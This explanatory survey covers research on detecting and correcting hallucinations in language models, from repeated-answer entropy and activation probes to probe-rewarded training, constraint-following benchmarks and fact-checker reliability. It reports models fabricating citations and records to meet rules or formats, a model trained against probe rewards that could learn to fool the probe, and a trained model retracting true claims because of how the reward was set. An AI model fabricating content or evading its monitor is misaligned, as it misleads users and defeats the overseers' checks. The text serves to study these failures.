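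Researchers often measure such a signal by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen false claim gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect signal scores 1.

### Comparing repeated answers

A model that has learned a fact should state it consistently, while its guesses should vary. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) tests for this using only the model's text. GPT-3 wrote 238 passages in the style of Wikipedia, mostly about people, and annotators found 27% of the 1,908 sentences accurate. GPT-3 then wrote 20 more versions of each passage. ChatGPT judged whether each version supported each sentence of the original, and a sentence's suspicion score was the share of versions that did not support it.

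The table compares this score with two alternatives. Average precision is high when a ranking puts the sentences being looked for first.

| Basis for ranking the sentences | Average precision, inaccurate sentences | Average precision, accurate sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 73.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-3's token probabilities (best version) | 87.5% | 54.0% |
| 20 other versions by GPT-3 | 93.4% | 67.1% |
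| First paragraph of the Wikipedia article | 93.6% | 73.1% |

GPT-3's other versions of a passage were almost as useful for finding inaccurate sentences as a paragraph from the real article. But the task was fairly easy, because nearly three quarters of the sentences were inaccurate and some passages were completely made up. When Manakul and colleagues excluded those passages and looked only for sentences that were entirely wrong, average precision was 53%, compared with 30% for ranking the sentences at random.

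Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measured disagreement more exactly. Their method, published in *Nature*, puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, so a change of wording doesn't count as a change of answer. If *p<sub>c</sub>* is the share of answers in group *c*, the semantic entropy is

$$SE = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

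Semantic entropy is 0 when all the answers mean the same thing, and it rises as they spread over more groups with different meanings. For a biography, the method first splits the text into claims. For each claim, a language model writes questions that the claim would answer, and the original model answers each question three more times without seeing the biography. The method calculates the entropy of those three answers and the original claim, then averages the entropy over the claim's questions.

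Here are some invented answers to questions about Mary I.

| Question | Original claim and three new answers | Group sizes | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was her father? | Henry VIII; King Henry VIII; her father was Henry VIII; it was Henry VIII | 4 | 0 |
| Where was she born? | Windsor; Greenwich; she was born in Greenwich; Hampton Court | 2, 1, 1 | 1.04 |
| Where was she born? (a model that always makes the same mistake) | Windsor; at Windsor; Windsor; she was born in Windsor | 4 | 0 |

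If every wording counted as a separate answer, the first two rows would both score 1.39, the maximum for four answers. Grouping answers by meaning distinguishes the well-known father from the uncertain birthplace, but not from the birthplace in the last row, which is wrong every time.

The grouping can also be wrong. A Llama 2 model, asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, sometimes gave the full date, 1 October 1998, and sometimes only the year. The method put these answers in separate groups and so flagged a correct answer.

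Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on answers about one sentence long, using five sets of questions and six models. Its average AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy calculated over exact wordings. On 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people, it also detected errors better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

### Errors that the model repeats

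Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next, and state that it does not help with consistent ones. Chauhan's DECK taxonomy sorts errors into four types by stability and token probability, and shows which of two signals, disagreement between answers or low probability, would reveal each type.

| | Different wrong answers each time | Same wrong answer each time |
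|---|---|---|
| High token probability | Drift: disagreement reveals it | Entrenched: neither signal reveals it |
| Low token probability | Confabulation: both signals reveal it | Knotted: low probability reveals it |

A second language model acting as judge is another outside check. It might catch an entrenched error, but only if it has not learned the same misconception.

Chauhan's results suggest that repeated answers may become less useful for detecting errors as models improve. On a set of trivia questions, the best measure of disagreement between answers had an AUROC of 0.81 for Llama-3-8B but about 0.65 for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. One likely reason is that stronger models get more of the easy questions right, so a larger share of their errors are ones they repeat each time they answer.

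Models can also make stable errors about obscure subjects. When GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash did not know a little-known person's occupation, they sometimes settled on a common answer such as "politician" and repeated it confidently. On unanswerable questions, the three models confidently invented answers about 90% of the time, and no measure based on disagreement, probability or a judge's opinion scored above 0.59. GPT-4o's own estimate of how likely its answer was to be true scored 0.33, meaning it was more confident when it should have declined.

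All of these tests used short answers. Matching claims across several biographies is harder than matching one-line answers, because each biography may cover different facts.

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and found a handful of clear inconsistencies. This adds little to the case for using disagreement to find errors, because an answer can change after a new search result or a model update as well as when the model is guessing. Comparing answers could also miss several other weaknesses that Full Fact found, because they could easily recur every day. These include giving outdated figures as current and stating one rule for the whole UK when its four nations have different rules.

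### Reading the model's activations

Repeated answers are also slow to produce, whereas a probe needs only the original answer. As a model processes each token, every layer calculates a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that estimates some property from these activations.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built probes that flag invented details while the model is writing. They focused on names, dates, places and citations because these have a clear start and end in the text. Models wrote detailed answers to LongFact questions and to a new set ten times as large. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each detail and labelled it as supported or not. The simplest probe gives token *i* the score

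$$p_i = \sigma(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{h}_i + b)$$

where **h**<sub>i</sub> is the token's activations at a layer near the end of the model, **w** and *b* are learned numbers, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. A detail gets the highest score of any of its tokens. In "born in 2002", for example, only the last digits may be wrong.

A stronger version also trains adapters, small sets of extra parameters inside the model. The table shows AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B.

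| Test | Semantic entropy | Simple probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

Farquhar and colleagues, however, had found that semantic entropy did better than their simple probe, which had an AUROC of 0.69 and did even worse on unfamiliar kinds of question. But they trained the probe on 400 examples per question set, while Obeso and colleagues used about 25,000 labelled answers for their main models. The length of the training answers also mattered. Probes trained on long answers worked nearly as well on short answers as probes trained on short ones, but probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long ones.

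Even the stronger probe misses many errors. On LongFact, it catches 72% of unsupported details at a setting that wrongly flags 10% of supported ones. In an answer with 100 details, 20 of them unsupported, it would flag about 14 of the unsupported details and 8 of the supported ones. If only 2 were unsupported, most of its flags would be false alarms. Obeso and colleagues also tested the probe on SimpleQA's short questions, stopping the model whenever the probe's score got too high. Meaningfully reducing hallucinations this way meant losing about half of the correct answers, and they consider the method too unreliable for practical use.

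Focusing on names and dates can also miss false connections between real things. A false claim that one real person taught another, for example, contains no invented name to flag, although the labelling sometimes marked a whole phrase in such cases.

### Falsehood or unfamiliarity

A high AUROC shows that a probe agrees with its labels, not necessarily that it detects falsehood. Obeso and colleagues counted a detail as hallucinated if the search contradicted it or found too little information. To check the labels, they planted errors in passages paraphrased from Wikipedia. The labelling caught 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details. If those rates held in an ordinary answer with 100 details, 20 of them false, about 29 would be labelled hallucinated, and about 13 of those would be true. Those 13 would probably include many obscure facts, so a probe could score well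 partly by detecting obscurity.

The mathematics result suggests that the probes detect more than that. They were trained only on names, dates and similar details, yet they could often distinguish wrong solutions from right ones. Even this signal might partly reflect how difficult a problem is.

The probes also worked on text by other models. When a model processed another model's answer, its probe usually scored only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the model's own answers. Obeso and colleagues conclude that the probes mostly detect general signs of factuality. The probes have no access to the activations of the other model that wrote the text, so they can't be detecting that model's uncertainty. They may detect whether the model processing the text has learned the same fact. Probes did better on text from smaller models, which fits this explanation because a larger model can state true facts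 that the model with the probe never learned.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that activations mainly show whether a model is recalling something it has learned, true or false. A model might complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because his name often appears near that city's in its training data. The internal process then resembles correct recall. It looks different when the model has learned nothing about a person and produces a city anyway.

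One study gave Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 sentences to complete. For each wrong answer, it blocked the model's later processing from using the subject's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, the study called the error associated, because it depended on a learned link to the name. It called the other errors unassociated. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers and made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors.

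Existing detection methods separated Llama's unassociated errors from its correct answers well (AUROC 0.86 to 0.93) but did much worse on its associated errors (0.48 to 0.69). After being trained to decline questions, the model declined 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors, but only 33% of those that had led to associated ones.

The share of Llama's errors that were associated rose with the subject's fame, from about 1% for the least-viewed subjects on Wikipedia to about 29% for the most-viewed. A probe should therefore catch most invented details about an obscure judge but miss more of the errors about a president.

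These experiments used one-line completions by fairly small models. Cheang and colleagues also sorted the errors partly by how closely the internal process resembled correct recall, which guaranteed some similarity between associated errors and correct answers. But further tests that changed other parts of the process gave the same pattern. The pattern also fits the finding by Ferrando and colleagues that recognising a name makes a model less likely to decline to answer.

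Knowledge of a subject can also make errors easier to catch. According to *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (2025), models caught a larger share of false statements where they could fill in more of the missing facts correctly. A model that has learned Mary's birthplace, rather than just a strong association between her name and a palace, can compare "Windsor" with what it learned.

A probe that detects errors can't necessarily be used to fix them. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) examines whether the direction in a model's activations that reveals hallucinations can also be used to correct them, and its title indicates that it cannot. The direction may accompany false claims without causing them.

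### Training the model with its own probes

*Features as Rewards*, published in February 2026 by researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire, uses probes to identify where a model should reconsider its answer and then to score what it writes in response. The researchers worked with Gemma-3-12B, an open Google model.

Gemma first wrote about 77,000 long answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, split them into nearly five million claims and checked each one twice on the web. It marked 65% as supported and 23% as unsupported. The remaining 12% lacked enough evidence or got conflicting verdicts. The average answer had 65 claims, of which 15 were unsupported.

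Two detection probes were trained on these labels. One finds where each claim starts and ends, and the other estimates the probability that the claim is unsupported. When that probability reaches 70%, the system shows Gemma the claim separately and asks Gemma to maintain, retract or correct it. In one example, Gemma had written that the European Commission blocked a purchase by Siemens in 2005. When shown the claim, Gemma responded that it was not aware of such a case in that year. This counts as a successful retraction because the real decision came in 2019.

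Before training, Gemma made attempted corrections that Gemini judged successful only 15% of the time, and 73% failed to address the actual error. Gemma did better at retractions, with 69% successful. The researchers used hundreds of thousands of these graded attempts to train two more probes, one to score corrections and one to score retractions.

During reinforcement learning, Gemma wrote 32 responses to each flagged claim, and the relevant probe supplied most of the reward. The original Gemma also judged the responses, so unreadable ones lost points and vague ones received no reward. A successful correction could receive more reward than a successful retraction, because otherwise the model might have retracted everything.

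For the main test, the trained model again wrote 32 responses to each flagged claim. The system chose the most common action, then the response that the probes scored highest. It inserted that response into the answer, and the model continued from there. The table shows averages from three training runs.

| Stage | Unsupported claims per answer | Reduction, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | – |
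| Trained model, nothing inserted | 15.8 | 10 |
| Trained model, corrections and retractions inserted | 9.6 | 35 |
| After counting the claims they resolve | 7.4 | 13 |

The largest part of the total 58% reduction is indirect: the model makes fewer unsupported claims after a correction or retraction appears in the text. This is not mainly because it makes fewer claims overall, since the number per answer fell only from about 64 to 59. Much of the effect does not require training. When the researchers inserted the untrained model's own responses at the places its probes flagged, unsupported claims fell by 26% before any were counted as resolved, and by 31% in total.

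The system can also show its responses separately, leaving the answer unchanged. With one separate response per flagged claim, the trained model's reduction was also 31%. In a single run, fine-tuning Gemma on the graded responses without reinforcement learning gave a reduction of 39% with insertions and 10% without them.

The last row of the table counts a retracted claim as resolved, although the reader doesn't get the right fact. The detection probes caught a little over half of the unsupported claims. The model corrected 22% of those it was caught on and properly retracted 36%, or about 1.2 corrections and 1.9 retractions per answer.

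The model also withdrew or changed about 0.9 true claims per answer, and the table's figures are net of these. Before training, Gemma maintained roughly 38% of the true claims that the probes had wrongly flagged. After training it maintained almost none, because the reward gave no credit for maintaining a flagged claim. The trained model is better at repairing claims, but its response to a flag no longer helps show whether the claim needs repair.

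Some responses were worse than the original error. Gemma invented a businessman and a company for *Eisner v. Macomber*, a real US Supreme Court case, then wrote a retraction suggesting that the case itself did not exist. In about 3% of answers, an incorrect response like this near the beginning derailed the rest.

One comparison bears on whether the model's activations contain information that its output does not. The researchers had the untrained Gemma write 256 responses to each flagged claim, then selected among them using either the probes or Gemma's own ratings from 1 to 10. The responses selected with the probes resolved 34% of the unsupported claims that the system had caught, compared with 22% for those selected with Gemma's ratings. In an earlier version of the project, training Gemma on its own ratings increased hallucination.

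The activations therefore contained useful information missing from Gemma's ratings. However, the probes were trained on a very large number of Gemini's grades, whereas Gemma gave its ratings without training on them. Training can make a model state more of this information, as LoVeC does with confidence scores.

### Whether the model can learn to fool the probe

If a probe supplies the reward during training, the model might learn to change its activations so that the probe classifies false claims as true. The model would then still make false claims, but the probe would no longer flag them.

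The Goodfire researchers try to prevent this by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the trained model's responses. The trained model can therefore fool these probes only through the text it writes, not by changing its own activations. Training never rewards the model for avoiding a flag from the detection probes, so it creates no direct incentive to evade them.

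The results mostly support this defence. Gemini's web checks found fewer unsupported claims, so the gains were not limited to the probes' scores. The reward probes also chose equally good responses whether they used the trained model's activations or the frozen copy's. The researchers accept that longer training could still teach the model to evade the probes.

The defence does not protect against mistakes by Gemini, which both labelled the probes' training data and graded the final answers. The researchers checked more than 500 randomly chosen examples by hand, repeating the web searches, but do not report an error rate. If Gemini tends to accept a certain kind of wrong correction, the probes could learn to reward it, and the final evaluation would count it as a success.

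## Does meeting the conditions of a request show that the answer is supported?

Probes and repeated answers are used to look for signs that a claim is false. A simpler safeguard is to have the model compare its draft with the request. Many requests set conditions, which researchers call constraints, such as a number of items, a range of dates or a type of source. Models that reason before they reply can check each constraint as they reason, and the hope is that a model careful enough to meet them all will also get its facts right.

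Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Satisfies*, gave this idea an exact form. They treat a factual question as a set of constraints, each with a verifier *V*, a test that returns 1 if the answer *Y* meets the constraint and 0 if it does not. An answer to a question with *K* constraints is correct if

$$V_1(Y) \times V_2(Y) \times \dots \times V_K(Y) = 1$$

Suppose someone asks for a film by a certain director that won a certain award. One verifier checks who directed the film, and the other checks whether it won. If both return 1, the film meets every constraint, which under this definition guarantees that the answer is correct. But these verifiers need a reliable record of films and awards, while a model that reviews its own draft has only the draft, the request and its memory.

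The definition also suits short answers better than long ones, because long answers contain many claims that no constraint covers. A user might ask for a biography of Mary I that is under 100 words and names both her parents. The biography could meet both conditions and still include the invented ring for her gardener.

### Constraints on the text and on the world

A reader can check some constraints from the answer alone, such as whether it has ten items and whether each title begins with B. Other constraints concern facts outside the answer, such as whether a book exists and whether a particular author wrote it. An invented title can begin with B, so passing the first-letter test doesn't show that the book exists.

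Dates can mislead because they often come from the answer itself. If a user asks for books from the 1970s and the model writes "(1974)" after a title, that year meets the condition even if the book came out in a different year or does not exist.

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) describes a test with 36 constraints that a program can verify from the text alone. The researchers rejected a constraint involving anagrams because the program would have to know which rearrangements of letters are English words. A high score on such a test therefore does not indicate whether the content is true.

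The two kinds of constraint conflict when a model knows too few facts that fit. Suppose a reader asks for ten novels by a writer, all with titles beginning with B. The writer published 40 novels, five of them with titles beginning with B, and the model knows four of the five. The model could reply in several ways.

| Reply | Ten titles? | All begin with B? | Real novels by this writer |
|---|---|---|---|
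| The four it knows, with a note that it knows no others | No | Yes | 4 of 4 |
| The four, plus six of the writer's other novels | Yes | No | 10 of 10 |
| The four, plus six novels by other people | Yes | Yes | 4 of 10 |
| The four, plus six invented titles | Yes | Yes | 4 of 10 |

All four replies contain the same four correct titles. Only the last two pass both tests on the text, and only they mislead the reader. If the model drafts the second reply and then checks it against the request, the check will find six titles with the wrong first letter. The model has no correct titles to replace them with, so the check will make the answer worse unless the revised reply states this.

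Scoring can discourage a model from admitting that a task is not feasible. One of the 36 constraints tells the model to avoid a given letter. GPT-5.2 failed this test 493 times, but in 443 of those cases the forbidden letter appeared in an explanation that the task was not feasible. DeepSeek V4 Pro failed 628 times and gave such an explanation only three times. If the score depends only on the letter, an honest explanation fails just as a careless attempt does.

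### KITAB's lists of books

In *KITAB*, Abdin, Gunasekar and colleagues (2023) measured both kinds of failure in requests much like the one above. They chose 611 authors, nearly all at random from Wikidata, and collected their books from Open Library, a public catalogue. They then created 12,989 requests, each naming an author and setting one or two constraints on the books. The constraints covered the title's first or last letter, how many words it had, whether it contained a person's or city's name, and the publication date. One request asked for all the books by Toni Morrison first published between 1970 and 1980.

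Each title in an answer belongs to one of three groups, so their shares add up to one:

$$p_{\text{not by the author}} + p_{\text{meets the constraint}} + p_{\text{fails the constraint}} = 1$$

The last two groups contain only books by the author. A separate measure, completeness, is the share of the author's qualifying books that the answer includes. The scoring was lenient, accepting slightly different versions of a title and, for length constraints, titles one word too long or too short.

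GPT-4 answered in three ways: from memory, by first listing all the author's books and then picking those that qualified, and with a complete list supplied by the researchers. The table shows its results for requests with one constraint on the books.

| Measure | From memory | Listing the books first | Complete list supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not by the author | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| By the author, meets the constraint | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
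| By the author, fails the constraint | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Completeness | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.70 |

When GPT-4 listed an author's books before applying the constraint, it failed the constraint less often but gave more titles that were not by the author. In its first lists, 42% of the titles were by someone else or did not exist, and applying the constraint removed only some of them. Abdin and colleagues also noticed that the model's first lists sometimes included wrong titles that would later meet the constraint.

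A complete list of the author's books nearly eliminated titles by other authors, but 21% of the titles still failed the constraint, compared with 24% from memory. This comparison understates the improvement, because among books that were by the author, the share that failed fell from about 32% to 21%.

The results for first and last letters show that an answer can fail either test while doing well on the other.

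| Measure | First letter, from memory | First letter, list supplied | Last letter, from memory | Last letter, list supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not by the author | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| By the author, meets the constraint | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| By the author, fails the constraint | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.69 |

When GPT-4 was asked to list, from memory, an author's books whose titles begin with a given letter, 41% of the titles it gave were not by that author, and 9% were by the author but began with the wrong letter. KITAB does not check the first letter of titles that are not by the author. If all of those began with the right letter, 91% of GPT-4's titles would pass a first-letter test, but only 50% would be correct answers.

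By contrast, with the complete list and a constraint on the last letter, every title was a real book by the right author, but 69% ended in the wrong letter. A model has to select a title before it generates the last letter, which probably makes this constraint harder to meet.

Some titles in the first group may be real books by other people, and Abdin and colleagues avoid calling the group hallucinated because nobody has a list of every book ever written. They did, however, find many titles that a web search could not locate. A manual check suggested that gaps in their catalogue affected fewer than 5% of the requests to GPT-4.

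They also measured how restrictive each request was. If *S* of an author's *N* books qualify, its constrainedness is

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{S}{N}$$

Five of the novelist's 40 books qualify, so the share that doesn't is 0.875, close to the average of 0.90 for KITAB's first-letter requests. For most types of constraint, GPT-4 did worse as fewer books qualified. The exceptions were constraints on the last letter and on city names.

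### Later models on the same test

Microsoft researchers ran KITAB on nine models for *Eureka* (2024), a broad evaluation of that year's leading models. They also ran IFEval, which tests whether models follow constraints on the text, such as writing 450 to 500 words or giving the whole answer in JSON, a structured data format. The strongest models followed every instruction in 80% to 82% of the IFEval prompts. But when the models listed an author's books from memory under one constraint, no model had more than about 55% correct titles, and 21% to 42% of the titles were not by that author.

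When models answered from memory, adding a second constraint lowered the best result to 44%. With one constraint, supplying the complete list raised the best result to 89%. Listing the books first harmed GPT-4's answers, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B gave slightly fewer titles by other authors when they did this.

Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) compares newer reasoning models on the same two tests. Phi-4-reasoning is the company's Phi-4 model trained further on worked-out reasoning, mostly in mathematics, science and programming. The KITAB rows below cover requests that put one constraint on the books.

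| Measure | Phi-4 | Phi-4-reasoning | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 62.3% | 83.4% | 81.8% | 91.5% |
| Correct titles, from memory | 19.3% | 23.2% | 53.7% | 37.9% |
| Completeness, from memory | 8.2% | 4.9% | 20.3% | 4.2% |
| Correct titles, list supplied | 88.5% | 93.8% | 84.7% | 94.0% |
| Completeness, list supplied | 68.1% | 74.8% | 69.2% | 76.1% |

OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, was the best of the four at following instructions about the text. But when it answered from memory, a much lower share of its titles were correct than GPT-4o's, and it found only 4% of the qualifying books. It may have learned less about books than GPT-4o, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

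The two Phi models are a fairer comparison because one is built from the other. Reasoning training raised the IFEval score by 21 points. When the model answered from memory, the training raised the share of correct titles by only four points, and completeness fell by three. When the model was given the list, both KITAB measures improved by five points or more, so better checking helps most when the model has the right facts.

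### Citations from a given period

Requiring references from a given range of years can expose the same weakness in citations. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) asked four models to write a short academic paragraph with five references, without letting them search. One version of the task also included a date requirement. A program then looked for each reference in two large databases of academic papers.

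| Model | References found, any year | References found, limited years | References outside the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 38.1% | 11.9% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o | 23.5% | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 9.0% | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.6% |

The models almost always kept to the required years, but the share of references that the program could find fell sharply. About one in a thousand of GPT-4o's references fell outside those years, yet the program could find only about one in fifty of all the references it gave. An automatic check of the years would have passed nearly all of these lists.

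Some missing references were real. The program put partial matches in a separate "unresolved" category. The researchers checked 35 of these by hand and judged 16 invented and 4 real, but could not settle the other 15. They did not check whether the real papers supported the paragraph, and HalluHard found that correctly cited sources often do not support the claim.

A condition does the most harm when it excludes most of what the model knows, as the date limit did. Every range ended in 2025 and most were short, so the models had to cite recent papers, which they had seen least often in training. When the researchers instead asked for eight references grouped by approach, with no limit on years, the share of Claude Sonnet's references that the program found rose to 47.5%.

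Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, found the same tendency with a looser request. All ten models invented more references when asked for "recent and influential" work than when asked for "seminal and foundational" work. The reported rates are 74.1% and 55.0%, but the study's own totals give an overall rate of about 42%, well below both, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

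### Journal articles only

If weak instruction-following were the problem, a model that reasons about the rules should do better. Niimi (2026) tested this in *Distortion Instead of Hallucination* by asking GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for ten famous peer-reviewed journal articles on each of 25 computer science topics, such as diffusion models. Much of the best-known work in these fields appears at conferences, so a model that recalled the most famous papers would often break the journal-only rule.

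Twenty students looked up the records in Google Scholar, and Niimi checked their findings. The first three rows of the table come from the study's figures. The last row is the remainder, assuming those three groups do not overlap. It should consist of real journal articles, some with small errors such as a wrong page number.

| Type of record | GPT-5.2, no reasoning | GPT-5.2, reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, high reasoning |
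|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real, but not a journal article | 74.8% | 13.2% | 66.0% | 26.0% |
| Real, but altered to look like a journal article | 4.8% | 10.8% | 6.8% | 12.8% |
| Invented | 8.0% | 10.8% | 6.0% | 12.0% |
| Remaining records | 12.4% | 65.2% | 21.2% | 49.2% |

(One of Niimi's tables gives 8.8% for GPT-5.2's invented records without reasoning, but the count of 20 out of 250 in another table makes it 8.0%.)

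With reasoning, both models broke the rule far less often, but they altered and invented more records. In one altered record, the model gave the right title, authors and year for Autoformer, a well-known NeurIPS paper, but placed it in a journal and added a matching volume, issue and page range. A reader who searches for the title will find a real paper by the same people and may not check the other details. Many of the entirely invented records were surveys, whose titles are easy to make up for any topic.

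The reasoning models mainly replaced conference papers with real journal articles, since most of the fall in rule-breaking was matched by a rise in the remaining records. Niimi concludes that these models trade honest rule-breaking for distortions that are harder to detect, but that happened only in some cases. The rise in GPT-5.2's invented records, from 20 to 27, was small enough to be due to chance.

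The experiment shows that obeying the rule is a poor guide to accuracy. Both models became much better at keeping to journal articles, but the number of records with fully accurate details rose from 140 to 166 out of 250 for GPT-5.2 and fell from 158 to 123 for Gemini.

### Requests that leave no way to decline

Niimi's prompt required the models to return ten records, fill in every field and add no explanation. A model that could identify only four suitable articles would have broken these instructions by declining or by returning just those four. The models could indicate uncertainty only through a confidence score attached to each record.

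Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, tested the effect of such a format by asking 13 models the same unanswerable questions in different ways. One input was a social media post with 12,400 likes but no visible replies, and the question was what sentiment the replies expressed. When GPT-5.5 answered in ordinary prose, it pointed out 98% of the time that it had no replies to judge. When it had to fill in a JSON field for the sentiment, it invented an answer in all 40 attempts.

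When a field was required, ten of the 13 models invented an answer every time. Adding "insufficient evidence" as a permitted value helped only the most advanced models, and none of the nine open-weight models (those anyone can download) used it. An instruction not to infer the sentiment also failed in four of the six models that received it. Giving a model a way to decline is therefore worthwhile, but a developer can't assume the model will use it.

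The format does not always have this effect. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) reports that none of five models invented an answer to 5,760 questions about facts missing from a text they had received, in any of the formats tested. A model can search a text for a missing fact, but it cannot search its memory in a similar way for the sixth novel beginning with B.

### Attention to the words of the request

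The experiments so far examine only the answers. Yuksekgonul and colleagues looked inside the model for signs that it would fail to meet a constraint. They studied attention, the step in which a model draws information from earlier tokens as it processes a new one. To answer "In what year was this basketball player born?", for example, the model needs information from the tokens of the player's name.

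They gave Llama 2 models of three sizes more than 40,000 prompts about people, films, songs and other subjects. The models tended to be right when a lot of information flowed from the words that expressed the constraint, and wrong when little did. The researchers then trained a probe, SAT Probe, to predict whether the answer *Y* would meet constraint *k*:

$$P(V_k(Y) = 1) = \sigma(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{a}_k + b)$$

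This probe has the same form as the simple probe for invented names and dates, but **a**<sub>k</sub> lists how strongly each part of the model attends to the words of the constraint. When there are several constraints, the probe multiplies the probabilities that each is met. If it gives a film a 90% chance of having the right director and a 50% chance of having won the award, it gives a 45% chance that both are right.

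SAT Probe predicted errors about as well as the probability the model assigned to its own answer, and combining the two usually worked best. Unlike that probability, it also indicates which constraint the answer is likely to fail. It could often do so before the model had finished its computation. On most sets of questions, stopping the two smaller models early halved the time they spent on answers that would have been wrong.

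This result doesn't necessarily mean that attending to the request makes an answer accurate. Most of the constraints concerned facts about the world, and the researchers checked the answers against recorded facts, so an answer had to be correct to meet them. The attention pattern also predicted how famous a basketball player was. Strong attention may therefore partly reflect how much information the model has about the subject, which more care with the request cannot increase. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also found errors even when the model attended to the constraint, and they tested only short answers.

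### Training for instructions and training for faithfulness

Following a request and staying with the evidence appear to be separate skills. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Dancing in Chains* that training a model in either one damaged the other. They first trained LLaMA-7B, a small Meta model from 2023, to answer questions and write summaries from supplied documents. They then trained it on ordinary requests and replies, as developers do to make a chatbot.

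The second stage raised the model's score for following open-ended instructions from 0.30 to 0.74. On tasks where the model had to put the documents into its own words, its faithfulness to them fell from 0.82 to 0.55. Longer answers explain only part of this drop, since faithfulness also fell substantially among answers no longer than the reference answers.

The prompts for these tasks included an instruction not to add new information. The instruction-following score, however, came from GPT-4's ratings of replies to open-ended requests, where a helpful, detailed reply can earn a high rating without being based on any document. A model could therefore raise its score without obeying the prompts' instruction more often.

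The researchers also tried the opposite order, starting with Vicuna-7B, a chatbot built from the same LLaMA model, and then training it on documents. It became more faithful, but its instruction score fell by 38%. Its answers also became much shorter, but the score still fell by 22% among requests where answer length changed little.

Mixing both kinds of training data helped, but Wu and colleagues got better results with a method called RESET. The model writes several answers to each request, and separate judges score them for following instructions, faithfulness and performance on the task. The model then trains on the answer with the highest weighted total score. With 8,000 such examples, faithfulness rose by up to 19% over simple mixing, and the score for following instructions stayed about the same.

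These were small models from 2023, and the size of the conflict may be different in current ones. The conflict still appeared in the 2026 experiment with Qwen3-4B, where the checklist-only reward raised coverage but made fully supported answers rarer. RESET and the mixed rewards in that experiment both reduced the conflict by scoring the two qualities separately before combining the scores.

### Testing the answer twice

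An answer therefore needs one test against the request and another against evidence. For the ten novels, an ordinary program can do the first by counting the titles and checking their first letters. The second involves restating the conditions about the world as claims, such as "this novel exists" and "this writer wrote it", and looking for a source that supports each one. It must also cover claims the model added without being asked, such as a plot summary or a date.

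The score for meeting the constraints should be kept separate from the share of titles that are real. The reply with six invented titles meets both constraints on the text, but 40% of its titles are real novels by the writer. The reply with only the four known titles meets one of the two constraints, and all of its titles are real. Averaging the two results would give the replies similar scores, 70% and 75%, even though only the first contains invented titles.

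Running the tests in sequence can also add new invented titles. Suppose the evidence test removes the six invented titles. The list now has four items, so it fails the count, and a system that requires ten will ask the model for six more. The model will probably invent those as well, and in each round the checker may miss a false title. The system needs a rule for when to stop, and it has to accept a list of four titles with a note that it could not find any more.

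## Can an automatic checker tell supported claims from unsupported ones?

A checker's mistakes can leave an invented title in the list of novels or remove a real one. Every remedy depends on a checker's verdicts at some stage. Developers use them to set confidence thresholds, choose which sentences to edit and reward a model during training. Random mistakes would partly cancel out over thousands of training examples, but consistent ones do not. If a checker usually rejects true claims about obscure people because its searches find nothing, training against it will teach the model to leave such claims out, and an editor that relies on it will delete them.

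### Checkers and human annotators

The best-known comparison with people tested SAFE, the checker that searches Google for each claim. According to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*, Wei and colleagues found that SAFE agreed with human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 claims. They examined 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE right in 76. SAFE cost about a twentieth as much as the annotators.

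If those 100 cases are typical, SAFE was wrong on about 7% of all the claims and the annotators on about 21%, not counting any mistakes they shared. Wei and colleagues called this performance superhuman. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, objected that it might only mean "better than an underpaid crowd worker". The annotators' error rate supports his objection, because labels that are wrong on about a fifth of claims are a poor standard for judging a checker.

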